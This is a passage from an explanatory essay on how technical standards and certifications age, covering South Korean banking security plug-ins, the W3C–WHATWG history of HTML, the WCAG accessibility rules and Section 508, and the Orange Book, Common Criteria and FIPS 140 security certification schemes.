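North Korean hackers had already used flaws in such software to break into 61 South Korean institutions, according to police figures from 2023 that the study cites.

A survey of 400 people, matched to the country's internet users by age and sex, found that 97% of those who banked online had installed the software. Some 59% did not understand what it did, and only 15% knew that it ran all the time. About 52% would not have used it given a choice, although 44% thought it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers also checked the computers of 48 volunteers and found an average of nine such programs on each, and 24 on one. More than half the volunteers had versions from 2022 or earlier. Nearly all the volunteers were in their twenties and most were men, so the averages may not hold for the whole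 country.

### Why practice outlasted the law

The simplest explanation is that the banks' websites depended on the software. The makers of the keylogger-blocking programs accepted that the weak encryption option was a design flaw, but said they could not remove it because existing services used it. Fixing it properly means changing the program and the code on every bank's website, and the banks were reluctant to change systems that worked. Several makers instead restricted which websites could send instructions to their programs. Yun and colleagues write in their summary that the makers have patched all the flaws, but their detailed results show that many have only temporary protections of this kind.

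Customers also get the software from their bank or insurer, which may not offer the latest version. One insurance company was still distributing a February 2019 version of one program, although a government site had the newest version, from August 2023. The makers had little reason to hurry, because they sell to the banks and not to the people whose computers are at risk. One maker responded to a reported flaw by blocking the address that the researchers had used in their demonstration, so attackers could still use any other address.

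Liability probably added to the banks' caution, though nobody appears to have tested this. *Fintech 2026*, a legal guide by Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), states that financial firms still have to compensate customers for most hacking losses. If a theft followed, the first bank to drop the software would have to explain why it had stopped doing what its competitors do. A manager who abolishes forced password changes takes a similar risk.

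Banks could no longer use ActiveX once browsers had dropped it, but the software makers found another way for a web page to reach a program on the customer's computer, and the banks kept the same features. The government had stopped requiring the software to be installed, but it had not required banks to serve customers who had only an ordinary browser.

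## Web pages: HTML and the accessibility rules

South Korean banks turned to plug-ins partly because ordinary web pages could do so little. W3C published version 4.01 of HTML in December 1999 and did not finish a successor with new features until October 2014. HTML is now a living standard that its editors change almost daily. But governments cite W3C's accessibility rules in law, so W3C keeps those requirements fixed and updates only the advice on how to meet them.

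### The browser makers break away

HTML marks which parts of a page are headings, links or pictures. Many pages contain mistakes, such as a missing tag, and browsers have always guessed what the author meant. After 1999 W3C tried to move the web to XHTML, a version based on the stricter XML format, in which a browser must stop and report an error instead of guessing. XHTML 1.0 kept HTML's vocabulary, but XHTML 2, which W3C first drafted in 2002, was a new language not designed to work with existing pages.

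Browser makers saw little benefit in XHTML 2, because they would have had to keep supporting existing web pages anyway and web developers wanted pages that behaved like programs. At a W3C workshop in June 2004, Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML instead, and the participants voted against it. Within days, engineers from Mozilla, Opera and Apple announced their own group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG).

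The WHATWG began by specifying exactly how a browser should treat faulty HTML, which W3C had not done. Its editor, Ian Hickson, worked out the rules largely by studying what existing browsers did. Browsers that follow these rules build the same page from the same faulty markup.

W3C agreed to work with the WHATWG in October 2006 and closed its XHTML 2 group in 2009, according to Pulse 2.0's *W3C And WHATWG Agree To Collaborate On A Single Version Of HTML* (2019). Like OSI, XHTML 2 depended on companies that were building something else, and it never became a finished standard.

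The two organisations split again in 2012, mainly over whether HTML should ever be finished. The WHATWG had dropped version numbers the year before. W3C wanted a stable edition, although Hickson had estimated that a fully tested one might take until 2022. W3C finished HTML5 in October 2014 by postponing the less settled features, and followed it with HTML 5.1 and 5.2. This left developers with two official descriptions of HTML that disagreed in places.

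W3C and the WHATWG settled their dispute in May 2019. Under the agreement published by W3C (2019), the WHATWG develops HTML and the DOM, the standard way for a program to read and change a page. W3C dropped its plans for HTML 5.3 and DOM 4.1, and now says on its website that the WHATWG's text "obsoletes all other previously-published HTML specifications".

### How a change gets into HTML

A new feature normally goes through these steps:

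1. Somebody proposes it on the WHATWG's public GitHub pages, where anyone can comment.
2. At least two browser makers say that they support it. This does not oblige them to build it, but editors prefer a firm plan and a working prototype.
3. Contributors write tests for web-platform-tests, a shared collection of small pages that engineers can run in any browser.
4. The editor decides whether the proposal has enough support and changes the text. Under WHATWG's *workstream policy*, only the editor or a deputy may do so.
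5. Contributors report a bug to each browser maker whose software fails the new tests.

In the second step, the WHATWG asks for implementers' support before it changes the text, but it does not wait for finished code. The IETF's old rule, by contrast, required two working implementations before a standard could advance. Anne van Kesteren, a WHATWG editor, told one contributor that a change needed at least two interested implementers, "ideally committed" (van Kesteren, 2017), and told another that "our process does not require two implementations" (van Kesteren, 2024). Ideas that lack implementers' support can develop elsewhere, such as in another standards body or on someone's own web page.

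The WHATWG began requiring tests and support after browser makers had ignored some changes and editors had reversed others. It wanted to avoid describing a web that did not exist. Van Kesteren wrote in *Working mode* that "we're writing fiction" without agreement between browsers.

WHATWG's *Improving interoperability* (2017) illustrates the newer process with "nomodule", a feature that tells modern browsers to skip a script meant for older ones. Every browser maker had indicated support, and engineers on WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, were contributing tests before the editors had accepted the change. Sometimes contributors write tests even earlier, to find out what browsers currently do before anyone proposes a change.

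Security is another argument for continuous editing. *Testing standards* (van Kesteren, 2017) argues that a standard nobody maintains leads to security problems, just as abandoned software does. The SSL versions that stayed in use for years support this. But a new text protects people only when browser makers act on it. HTML can change daily because browser makers can send updates to billions of devices, but a manufacturer of hospital equipment could not work to a standard that changed so often.

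### Snapshots for lawyers

Companies that contribute to a web standard agree not to charge for patents that a browser needs to follow it. Their lawyers want to know exactly what that promise covers, which is hard to establish when the text changes daily. The WHATWG therefore publishes a fixed copy, called a Review Draft, about every six months. In *First set of Review Drafts published*, Denicola told readers with no interest in patents that they could skip the announcement.

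The need for snapshots was clear well before the WHATWG adopted them. In a 2012 debate on W3C's mailing list, Wayne Carr of Intel argued that broader patent licences came with a more complicated process. Carr added that some industries would want to point to a fixed text and require suppliers to "do at least that". In July 2014 the WHATWG's community group at W3C asked contributors for patent commitments on a fixed copy of the URL Standard, which defines web addresses.

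Under the 2019 agreement, W3C can endorse a Review Draft as its own Recommendation, and expects to do so at least once a year. Both organisations use the same document, so they no longer have two diverging texts. W3C's process requires experience with working software, while the WHATWG's does not. They deal with this difference by marking in the margin how widely browsers support each feature. If fewer than two browsers support a feature, it is informative rather than required in W3C's edition.

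Lawyers and regulators can cite a dated snapshot without holding up anybody's work, but engineers are meant to use the living text. W3C's own specifications must cite the living text when they refer to HTML, and the WHATWG fixes mistakes there instead of publishing a separate list of corrections. A browser maker following the living text may therefore already have departed from the snapshot that a contract names.

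### Do browser companies control HTML?

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla appoint the WHATWG's Steering Group, which settles disputes that editors cannot resolve. Web designers, makers of screen readers and disabled users can propose changes and object to them but have no vote. In April 2018 all four companies opposed W3C's plan to approve DOM 4.1, and the plan stalled even though W3C had hundreds of other members, according to *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards*, a 2019 news report.

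The best defence of this arrangement is that browser makers could block any standard anyway by not implementing it. Giving other groups a majority on the committee would not have made Apple or Google write the code. XHTML 2 had the support of an official, broadly based body, but it failed without the support of browser makers.

But the requirement for two supporters protects outsiders less than it used to, because there are fewer independent browsers. Microsoft abandoned its own browser engine and since 2020 has built Edge on Google's. Google's Chrome accounts for roughly two-thirds of web use. Mozilla earns most of its income from a search agreement with Google, so two companies that support a feature may not be fully independent of each other.

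In 2025, a Google engineer asked whether browsers should drop XSLT, an old language for turning XML data into web pages. Weisz (2025) complained that the proposal had moved towards implementation with almost no positive support in the public discussion, and asked for a compulsory comment period before the WHATWG removed anything. Eric Meyer replied, on a podcast from the browser engine company Igalia, that people at other browser makers had also suggested removal, because XSLT relied on ageing code with security flaws and they thought few people used it. Google later announced that Chrome would stop running XSLT on most sites in November 2026.

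Meyer answers the charge that Google acted alone, but not Weisz's request for a fixed comment period. Browser makers can measure how many pages use a feature, but they can learn little from those figures about whether a small public service depends on it.

In theory, W3C can challenge the browser makers under the 2019 agreement. It can take an objection to the Steering Group, ask its own panel of technical experts for advice, refuse to endorse a Review Draft or, as a last resort, publish a different version. The experts' advice is not binding, and the WHATWG may end the agreement if W3C publishes its own version. Since browsers would probably ignore that version, refusing to endorse is W3C's only practical sanction.

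### Accessibility rules written around HTML

Many blind people use a screen reader, a program that reads a web page aloud. The program can describe a picture only if the page's author has supplied a description. W3C's first accessibility standard was *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines 1.0* (Chisholm, Vanderheiden and Jacobs, 1999), or WCAG 1.0. It divided 14 guidelines into checkpoints with three levels of priority. A page reached Level A if it met all the first-priority checkpoints and Level AAA if it met every checkpoint.

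W3C knew that web technology would change, so it put detailed instructions in a separate document of techniques, which it expected to update more often. But many of the checkpoints were still written for the web of 1999. Web authors had to use W3C formats where these were available and suitable, which discouraged the use of PDF and Flash. Pages had to remain usable with scripts turned off, or have an accessible alternative. This rule made sense when scripts were mostly decoration and screen readers handled them badly, but less so once pages such as webmail consisted largely of scripts.

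*Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.0* (Caldwell, Cooper and colleagues, 2008) replaced WCAG 1.0 after almost ten years. It sets out 61 success criteria, each of which a tester should be able to mark as met or not met. The criteria do not name HTML or any other format. W3C moved the explanations and examples into two companion documents, one on the purpose of each criterion and one on techniques for meeting it. Web authors do not have to use the listed techniques, so W3C can add new ones without changing anyone's obligations.

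One criterion deals with information that moves or blinks. If it starts by itself, lasts more than five seconds and appears alongside other content, there must be "a mechanism for the user to pause, stop, or hide it", unless the movement is essential. In 2011 an industry group published WebGL, which lets a web page draw three-dimensional graphics, and the criterion applied to it immediately. A spinning WebGL globe beside an airline's timetable needs a control such as a pause button, but a flight simulator does not, because its movement is essential. Under the corresponding checkpoint in WCAG 1.0, authors were supposed to avoid movement until browsers let users freeze it.

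Other criteria replaced vague words with numbers. WCAG 1.0 required "sufficient contrast" between text and background. WCAG 2.0 requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 for most text at Level AA. The ratio is (*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05), where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the brightness of the lighter and darker colours, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. On a white background, a grey with a value of 118 on the usual 0 to 255 scale has a ratio of 4.54 and passes. The next lighter grey looks the same but has a ratio of 4.48 and fails.

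The fixed layer has lasted well. W3C's list of corrections to WCAG 2.0, last changed in 2023, contains no substantive ones. One editorial correction concerns a constant that W3C had copied into the brightness formula from an outdated version of a colour standard, but the error makes no practical difference to the results.

At least one criterion, 4.1.1, did go out of date. It required authors to avoid certain markup errors because browsers and screen readers used to interpret them differently. The WHATWG's instructions for handling faulty HTML largely solved that problem. W3C removed the criterion from WCAG 2.2 in 2023 and added notes to the older editions that testers should treat it as always met for HTML. It was one of the few criteria that concerned a page's code more than what a person could do with the page.

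### "Until user agents"

Thirteen of the checkpoints in WCAG 1.0 were temporary. Each required authors to work around a missing feature "until user agents" (browsers, screen readers and similar software) provided it. The requirement would end when most of the user agents readily available to an author's audience had the feature. This sunset clause depended on an event instead of a date, which seemed a good fit because nobody in 1999 could predict when screen readers would improve.

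According to W3C (2001), its companion guidelines for browser makers included requirements meant to satisfy these clauses. But WCAG 1.0 did not say who would decide whether the clauses had been satisfied. In December 2000 the web developer Kynn Bartlett (2000) listed some of the questions a page author would have to answer, such as how many browsers must have the feature, whether old versions count, and whether the software must be free and run on every type of computer. W3C had no agreed answers and did not publish a list of the conditions that browsers had met.

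Three years later the web designer Dave Shea asked W3C's mailing list about a checkpoint that required a printed character, such as a vertical bar, between neighbouring links until browsers and screen readers presented them separately. Early screen readers had read such links as one, but by then they no longer did, and Shea asked whether a page without the bars would still fail Level AAA. Bartlett (2003) replied that it would, because web authors could not declare the condition met and W3C's working group had not taken on the job of doing so. Gregg Vanderheiden, one of the editors of WCAG 1.0, objected that the group had never formally decided whether a statement from W3C was necessary. His objection made little difference to web authors, because W3C's page on browser support, which was supposed to help them judge for themselves, was by then four years old (Panchang, 2003).

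A W3C task force went through the clauses one by one a week later. The table compares its views, from W3C's *IRC log of wai-wcag on 2003-12-17* (2003), with what WCAG 2.0 eventually required:

| Temporary duty in WCAG 1.0 | Task force's view, December 2003 | WCAG 2.0, December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid making the screen flicker | Keep | At most three flashes a second, unless they are small or dim enough |
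| Avoid movement | Cannot drop it yet | Movement allowed if users can pause, stop or hide it |
| Put sample text in empty form fields | Drop, as already proposed | No such requirement |
| Put characters between neighbouring links | "No longer a problem", but test it | No such requirement |

In January 2004 Wendy Chisholm of W3C asked the working group to decide on a checkpoint about where to put labels on forms. She had found that Internet Explorer, Mozilla, Netscape, Opera and three leading screen readers supported the newer method, but Safari did not. The group could keep the checkpoint or declare support "widespread enough". It planned to record such decisions in a revised edition of WCAG 1.0. Clark (2004), an accessibility writer, thought the group could easily collect the missing evidence by asking a dozen volunteers to try a test page. In February 2004 the group still lacked tests for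 several of the clauses, according to a plan from that month.

The revised edition never appeared, and W3C apparently never formally declared that any of the conditions had been met. It left the clauses out of WCAG 2.0 and did not mark WCAG 1.0 as superseded until May 2021. Meanwhile, public authorities often treated the temporary duties as permanent. Korpela (2004) complained that many of them cited WCAG 1.0 while "completely ignoring" the condition.

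By then some of the temporary measures had become a nuisance. Users could have to delete sample text from a form field before typing, for example. In February 2008 an unofficial group led by Clark, the WCAG Samurai (2008), published corrections that told authors not to add the sample text or the extra characters between links, although W3C's rules still called for both.

WCAG 2.0 only partly solved the problem. Authors may rely only on uses of a technology that are "accessibility supported", meaning that their users' browsers and screen readers can handle them. W3C's *Appendix B Documenting Accessibility Support for Uses of a Web Technology* explains that where support differs between versions, authors must go by the versions available to their users. This rule has no expiry date for W3C to declare, and it adjusts as software improves. But W3C again declined to specify how much software has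 to support a feature, so most of Bartlett's questions from 2000 remain unanswered.

### Section 508 and its editions

Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy and use technology that people with disabilities can use. The Access Board, a federal agency, issued the first detailed standards in December 2000. It sorted products into six groups: software, websites, telecommunications products, video and multimedia, self-contained machines such as photocopiers, and computers.

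Eleven of the sixteen rules for websites followed first-priority checkpoints in WCAG 1.0. The Access Board improved on the checkpoint about flickering, which banned flicker "until user agents" let people control it. The Board's rule banned flicker between 2 and 55 times a second, with no expiry, so an agency could test a page without checking what browsers could do.

The product groups aged less well, because a smartphone is a telephone, a computer, a web browser and a video player, so several sets of rules could apply to it at once. The Access Board convened an advisory committee in 2006, published drafts in 2010, 2011 and 2015, and issued the final rule in January 2017. Agencies had to comply a year later, but existing technology that met the old standards was exempt until they altered it.

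The 2017 rule organises requirements by what a product does. It applies WCAG 2.0, Levels A and AA, to websites, electronic documents and software, with a few exceptions for criteria that make sense only on the web. If a product has a function that the technical requirements do not cover, more general requirements apply, for example that a person who cannot see must have some way to use it. Much of the substance stayed the same. In a comparison summarised in Clym's *Web accessibility comparisons*, the Access Board rated the old rule on describing images as substantially equivalent to the new one.

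The rule cites WCAG 2.0 by date, and W3C issued the next edition less than five months after agencies had to start complying. US rules now cite different editions:

| Edition of WCAG | Published | Criteria at Levels A and AA | US rule that cites it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | December 2008 | 38 | Section 508, for federal agencies |
| 2.1 | June 2018 | 50 | Justice Department rule of 2024, for state and local governments |
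| 2.2 | October 2023 | 55 | Neither |

In 2026, the legal minimum for federal agencies is therefore still the 2008 edition of WCAG, which has no criteria written specifically for touchscreens. The rule for state and local governments was also out of date when the Justice Department issued it in April 2024, because WCAG 2.2 had come out six months earlier.

The old citations do limited harm because W3C designed each edition to include nearly everything in the previous one. A website that meets WCAG 2.2 also meets 2.0, except for an obsolete criterion on markup errors. Both US rules also accept other methods that give equal or better access. Agencies can therefore adopt the newest edition before the law changes, though nobody can require them to.

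### How often evaluators agree

Criteria that do not name a technology leave more to the tester's judgement. When W3C developed WCAG 2.0, it wanted at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators to agree on whether a page met a criterion. Giorgio Brajnik, Yeliz Yesilada and Simon Harper tested this by asking people to assess four web pages. In their first report, from 2010, 22 experts fell short of 80% agreement on about half the criteria. The experts missed 32% of the real problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were false alarms. The 27 non-experts missed 49%, and 42% of their reports were false alarms.

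A fuller analysis in 2012, with 25 experienced evaluators, produced more pessimistic results. Agreement averaged 70% to 75% and almost never reached 80%. The combined reports of two experienced evaluators gave the best results, but even these included at most 76% of the real problems. The study used a small sample of four pages, and the evaluators worked alone, whereas colleagues on a real audit might discuss difficult cases. The researchers also had to decide for themselves which problems were real. Still, these results suggest one expert's certificate of conformance is weak evidence that a complicated page meets every criterion.

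More exact wording can make evaluators agree without making pages more accessible. *Testability Costs Too Much*, in A List Apart, criticised a draft of WCAG 2.0 for requiring only that an image have a description, because W3C could not find a way to measure whether the description was good. An author could have passed by describing every picture as "image". The final text requires a description that serves the same purpose as the picture. This is a better rule, but evaluators can again disagree about whether a description meets it.

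A precise rule also doesn't ensure that people follow it. Software can check the contrast ratio of most text instantly, yet in early 2025 WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, found text with too little contrast on 79% of the million most popular home pages.

The US government has tried to make testing more consistent without changing the criteria. The Department of Homeland Security trains and certifies testers in a single step-by-step procedure, called Trusted Tester, which other agencies also use. The procedure names the testing tools, so the department has to revise it when the tools change, but Section 508 can stay as it is.

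## Security certificates for computer products

Certifying the security of a computer product takes much longer and costs far more than rechecking a website's accessibility after a change, and the certificate covers only one version, which the maker will soon replace. The US Defense Department published the first large set of criteria for such certificates in 1983. Later schemes changed who does the testing and who pays for it, but they still work badly for products that get monthly updates.

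### The Orange Book

Until the late 1960s, military agencies protected secret data by locking the computer in a vault. Time-sharing then let many people use one machine at once, including people who were not cleared to see everything on it. Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* describes how the Air Force and ARPA spent much of the 1970s paying contractors to design systems that could keep such users apart. Towards the end of the decade, the Defense Department decided to test commercial products against published criteria instead. In 1981 it set up what became the National Computer Security Center (NCSC) at the NSA to do this.

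The centre published its criteria in August 1983, and the department adopted them as a standard in December 1985. The formal title was *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, but everyone called the document the Orange Book after its cover. It sorted products into seven classes, each building on the one below. The counts are Lipner's and include repeat evaluations of the same product:

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
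|---|---|---|
| D | None | – |
| C1 | Users can control access to their files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins, audit records, no leftover data in new files | 32 |
| B1 | Security labels that users cannot override | 28 |
| B2 | Search for hidden channels that could leak data, severe penetration testing | 6 |
| B3 | A security core small enough to analyse completely | 5 |
| A1 | Mathematical verification of the design | 4 |

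The labels at B1 and above worked like military classifications. The operating system compared a file's label with the reader's clearance. It also stopped a program that had read a secret file from copying the contents into a file that people with lower clearances could open. Lipner calls these mandatory controls, as opposed to the discretionary controls of the C classes, which let users decide who may read their files.

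### Two or three years for a rating

A vendor submitted its product to the NCSC, which assigned evaluators at the taxpayer's expense. They studied the design, tested the security features and decided whether the product met every requirement of its class. Anderson (2020) writes in *Assurance and Sustainability*, a chapter of a security engineering textbook, that the evaluation could take two or three years and that "evaluated products were always obsolete".

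Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in mid-1996, but it did not receive a C2 security rating until late 1999, a few months before Windows 2000 replaced it. An earlier C2 rating for Windows NT probably applied to few customers' computers, because it covered only machines with no network connection and no removable disks, according to Schneier on Security's *Computer Security Standards Aren't Scoring In The Commercial World*.

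Vendors and evaluators also disagreed about what the criteria meant. A 1982 draft named real systems as examples of each class, but the NCSC removed the examples before publication. One of the draft's examples for C2 was RACF, IBM's product for controlling access to files on mainframes. In 1984 RACF was rated only C1, apparently because it did not ensure that new files were free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought ensuring this would slow the system down too much. An online forum for questions about the criteria collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000.

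The paperwork also grew, and by the mid-1980s evaluators wanted extensive design documents even for C2 and B1 products, because they could not otherwise understand how the products worked. Vendors hired people to write these documents, which their own programmers did not use.

The NCSC had expected vendors to start at C2, add labels to reach B1 and then move to higher classes as demand grew. But only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above. Digital Equipment, a large computer company, cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small. Even military users had trouble with mandatory controls, which made email almost unusable in a Navy experiment.

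The NCSC then concentrated on the lower classes. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". This worked better than the order to buy OSI products because most vendors submitted their standard operating systems for evaluation, so agencies could comply by buying what they would have bought anyway.

Lipner, who reviewed the original criteria and later managed security at Microsoft, calls the Orange Book a cautionary tale for people who want to mandate better security. Government was too small a market to change how companies built their products, and few customers valued the features that the higher classes required. The small number of evaluations at B2 and above supports his view. The scheme did encourage vendors to add access controls and audit records, though Lipner leaves open whether they would have done so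 without it.

### Keeping a rating through updates

A rating applied to only one version, so a new release of an operating system started without a rating. In 1989 the NCSC introduced the Ratings Maintenance Phase, or RAMP, to avoid repeating the full evaluation. Some of the vendor's engineers took a government course and qualified as security analysts. They examined every change to the product, recorded why it did not weaken security and sent the NCSC a report on the new release. If the NCSC accepted the report, it extended the rating.

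RAMP gave much of the checking to the vendor's own employees. This was a weakness, but they knew the product and could examine each change as it happened, which an outside team arriving two years later could not. At first the NCSC allowed RAMP only for classes C1 to B1, where the evaluators' own analysis was less demanding. RAMP did not shorten the first evaluation, so a vendor still waited years before it could use the quicker procedure.

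### The Common Criteria and who pays the laboratory

The NCSC evaluated only American vendors' products, and several European countries responded with criteria of their own, called ITSEC. Companies that sold on both sides of the Atlantic had to go through two evaluations. In the 1990s the governments merged their schemes into the Common Criteria, which works like this:

1. An industry group or government agency writes a protection profile, a list of security requirements for one type of product, such as a firewall or smartcard.
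2. The vendor writes a security target, which sets out what its own product is supposed to do and which parts the laboratory will examine.
3. The vendor chooses a licensed private laboratory and pays it to check the product against the security target.
4. A national agency reviews the laboratory's report and issues a certificate, which the other member countries are supposed to recognise.

Each evaluation has an assurance level from EAL1 to EAL7. The level measures how closely the laboratory examined the product, not how secure it is. In 2020, 85 of 1,472 certified products were at EAL6 or above, according to Anderson.

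The meaning of a certificate depends heavily on the profile used for the evaluation. Windows 2000 received a certificate at EAL4 in 2002, under a profile that assumed "a non-hostile and well-managed user community". Ten months later, the Blaster worm spread to Windows 2000 computers across the internet, where many users are hostile and nobody manages them all. The certificate was accurate, but a buyer who saw only "EAL4" could easily have misunderstood it.

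Anderson thinks the most damaging change was making the vendor arrange the evaluation, which ITSEC introduced and the Common Criteria kept. Vendors looked for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions, charge the least or finish soonest. Governments could in theory withdraw a careless laboratory's licence, but none ever did under ITSEC. He says that German evaluations are very strict and can cost three times as much as Hungarian ones, while Spain and Hungary let their laboratories go easy on vendors. He gives no pass rates to support this ranking, and says that people inside the system cannot discuss it publicly without causing a diplomatic incident.

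Buyers may not want a harder test either. If a thief exploits a bank's certified equipment to steal a customer's money, the bank can tell the court that it followed the industry's standards and that an independent laboratory approved the equipment. The certificate protects the bank whether or not certification made the equipment safer. The customer had the most reason to want a strict test but had no part in choosing the laboratory.

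Monthly security updates made the scheme even less suitable. The Common Criteria have a procedure called assurance continuity, which lets a vendor keep its certificate by describing a minor change. Larger changes need another evaluation. Anderson argues that in practice the criteria assume a vendor designs, builds and finishes a product in that order. By 2020 a new company selling devices that protect encryption keys could expect to spend several million euros and several years on certification.

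### Shorter tests and expiring listings

According to Lipner, independent researchers were regularly finding security flaws in commercial products by the late 1990s, and certified products fared no better than others. The member governments eventually concluded that detailed examinations, with all their design documents, had brought no benefit.

From about 2010 the American scheme, run by a part of the NSA called the National Information Assurance Partnership, moved away from assurance levels. A product must now meet a government-approved profile for its type. The laboratory runs the tests the profile specifies and searches public databases for known flaws, and it is normally expected to finish within 180 days. The product then goes on a public list, usually for two years, after which the government archives the entry unless the vendor renews it. The wider Common Criteria group adopted a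 five-year limit for new certificates in 2019.

The new American evaluations are easier to compare because every laboratory runs the same tests, and the expiry date makes vendors return for re-evaluation. But the tests mainly show whether the listed features work. In 2014 the American scheme said that broad evaluations of operating systems did not provide enough security to justify their cost. This was a large retreat, because the scheme's predecessor had been founded to carry out such evaluations.

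Firms and governments developed many of the newer profiles together, partly to stop individual firms from writing profiles that suited their own products. Anderson thinks vendors captured the process outside Europe anyway. Japanese companies, for example, have certified fax machines that do not encrypt faxes. Britain stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019, after deciding they were neither necessary nor sufficient for security.

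### What certificates do well

Most buyers cannot judge a product's security themselves. Anderson points out that even large banks lack the experts to do so, and that bad products drive out good ones when customers cannot tell them apart. A flawed test may therefore be better than none, especially if it stops sellers from making unchecked claims.

The early results of FIPS 140, NIST's standard for encryption equipment, support this argument. NIST reported in the early 2000s that laboratories had found security flaws in nearly half of the modules they tested. Many buyers would probably never have noticed these flaws, but vendors had to correct them to get a certificate.

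Smartcards are the best case for the Common Criteria. European intelligence agencies oversaw the testing laboratories for years, and Anderson accepts that this kept the evaluators honest for a while. Laboratories, card makers and government agencies also maintain a shared list of attack methods for testing new cards, so evaluators can use better attacks without any change to the criteria.

Even this system missed a serious flaw. In 2017 Czech researchers announced that certified chips from Infineon, a German manufacturer, had been generating weak RSA keys for at least five years. They found the flaw by studying the keys, without access to the secret design. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards. The strict tests had probably made the cards harder to attack physically, but they missed the mathematical mistake.

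### FIPS 140 and the cost of fixing a flaw

FIPS 140 is a standard for cryptographic modules, which are the chips, devices or software libraries that encrypt data for a larger product. NIST introduced it in 1994 and replaced it with FIPS 140-2 in 2001. *How Certification Systems Fail* traces both FIPS 140 and the Common Criteria to the Orange Book. The vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test the module, and officials from NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security then review the results.

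The standard has four levels of physical and other protection, with a wide gap between Levels 3 and 4. At Level 3 a vendor can encase the circuit in epoxy resin, but Anderson writes that an attacker can scrape it off some devices with a knife. Level 4 is so demanding that few devices have reached it. Many vendors aim for what the industry calls "level 3.5", although no certificate for that level exists.

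When US agencies are required to encrypt data, they must use validated modules. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats other encryption as "providing no protection", as if the data were in plain text. But a certificate applies to an exact version of the module. If the vendor fixes a security flaw, the repaired version is not validated until the programme accepts it. Until then, an agency has to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired one that officially gives no protection.

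The programme has procedures to make this easier. Under FIPS 140-2, a vendor could use a shorter procedure to fix publicly reported vulnerabilities. According to NIST, from October 2018 the government's basic review fee was $8,000 to $10,000 for a new module, $4,000 for some substantial changes and nothing for several kinds of smaller change. Vendors also had to pay the laboratory. Anderson still concluded in 2020 that FIPS 140 could not handle regular updates.

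The required tests can also introduce faults. In 2019 Yubico replaced some certified versions of its security keys because the random numbers they produced just after starting up were partly predictable. Those numbers contained data left over from the self-tests that FIPS 140 requires. The company's ordinary keys did not have the fault. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) cites this case but still treats "no validation, no purchase" as a sensible minimum for buyers.

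### The queue

Officials had trouble keeping up with the applications. In 2020 NIST reported a "significant backlog", and in June 2022 NIST repeated the warning.

One application, for a Fortinet wireless network product, had been on the programme's public list for at least 348 days by May 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. It spent 183 of those days waiting for a review, 111 in a stage called "coordination", and 54 in comments and replies. More reviewers might have saved months without making the test any easier.

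In June 2024 the programme began issuing interim validations, which last two years instead of five, for modules submitted before 2024. It also automated part of the paperwork. In July 2026 FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, counted 614 certified modules, 285 under review and 234 still in laboratories. On 30 November NIST's *Modules In Process List* contained 181. If the two counts cover the same stages, the number under review fell by more than a third in four months. One computer drive on the November list had been waiting for review since August 2025, though a module also stays at that stage until its laboratory pays the fee.

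### The deadline of September 2026

The backlog mattered more because NIST was replacing FIPS 140-2 with a new edition. The timetable allowed six years from the first applications to the end of the old certificates:

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | The Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 |
| September 2020 | Vendors could apply under FIPS 140-3 |
| April 2022 | Vendors could no longer get new certificates under FIPS 140-2 |
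| 21 September 2026 | Last day for using FIPS 140-2 modules in new systems |

The new edition made few major technical changes, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. It cites a 2012 ISO/IEC standard instead of setting out its own requirements. That standard was already seven years old when FIPS 140-3 took effect. ISO and IEC have since published a 2025 edition, so the American rule again depends on an old version. NIST handled the list of approved algorithms better. It moved the list from a fixed document to a web page so that officials could update it faster, according to NIST's *CMVP-Approved Security Functions and Methods*.

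NIST had set the September 2026 date by 2020 and appears to have kept to it, despite the backlog. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported on 21 September that the remaining certificates were becoming "historical". Under NIST's rules, agencies may keep using historical modules, and even buy more, but only for existing systems, so the deadline doesn't force them to switch off working equipment.

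FedRAMP gave cloud companies three options if their replacement modules were still in the queue: switch to a module already certified under FIPS 140-3, keep the historical module with its expired certificate, or switch early to a new module that was still awaiting its certificate. A company that chose either of the last two had to record an open vulnerability, even though the new module might be better than the old one.

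Voting machines also depend on these certificates. The US Election Assistance Commission, which oversees tests of the machines, said in *Use of “Historical” FIPS modules* (2026) that the change was a challenge for its own programme.

The certification delay is now holding up the move to post-quantum encryption, even though NIST, which runs the validation programme, is urging organisations to move faster. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added two of the new algorithms in April 2025 but did not receive its certificate until about 19 months later (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). Hurst found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 validation records covered either algorithm. Web browsers can already use post-quantum methods to agree on keys, but agencies that need certified products have far less choice.

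### Withdrawing certificates when attacks improve

A certificate with an expiry date lapses on schedule, whatever attackers have learned in the meantime, but a laboratory can also withdraw it early. Anderson draws a comparison with insurance laboratories, which have tested locks and alarms for more than a century. In 2000 a laboratory might have required a high-security lock to resist picking for ten minutes but not tested it against bumping, in which a burglar strikes a specially cut key to make the pins jump. By 2010 better tools had made bumping a major threat. Laboratories in Germany and some other countries have withdrawn certificates as attacks improved, but American ones seem reluctant to do so, perhaps because they fear lawsuits.

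Insurers have good reason to want strict tests, since they pay for many burglary losses. Their laboratories' interests are less clear, because the laboratories get much of their income from testing fees. Anderson's comparison suggests that the threat of legal action can outweigh a financial interest in accurate certificates, though he does not say how many certificates were withdrawn in either country.

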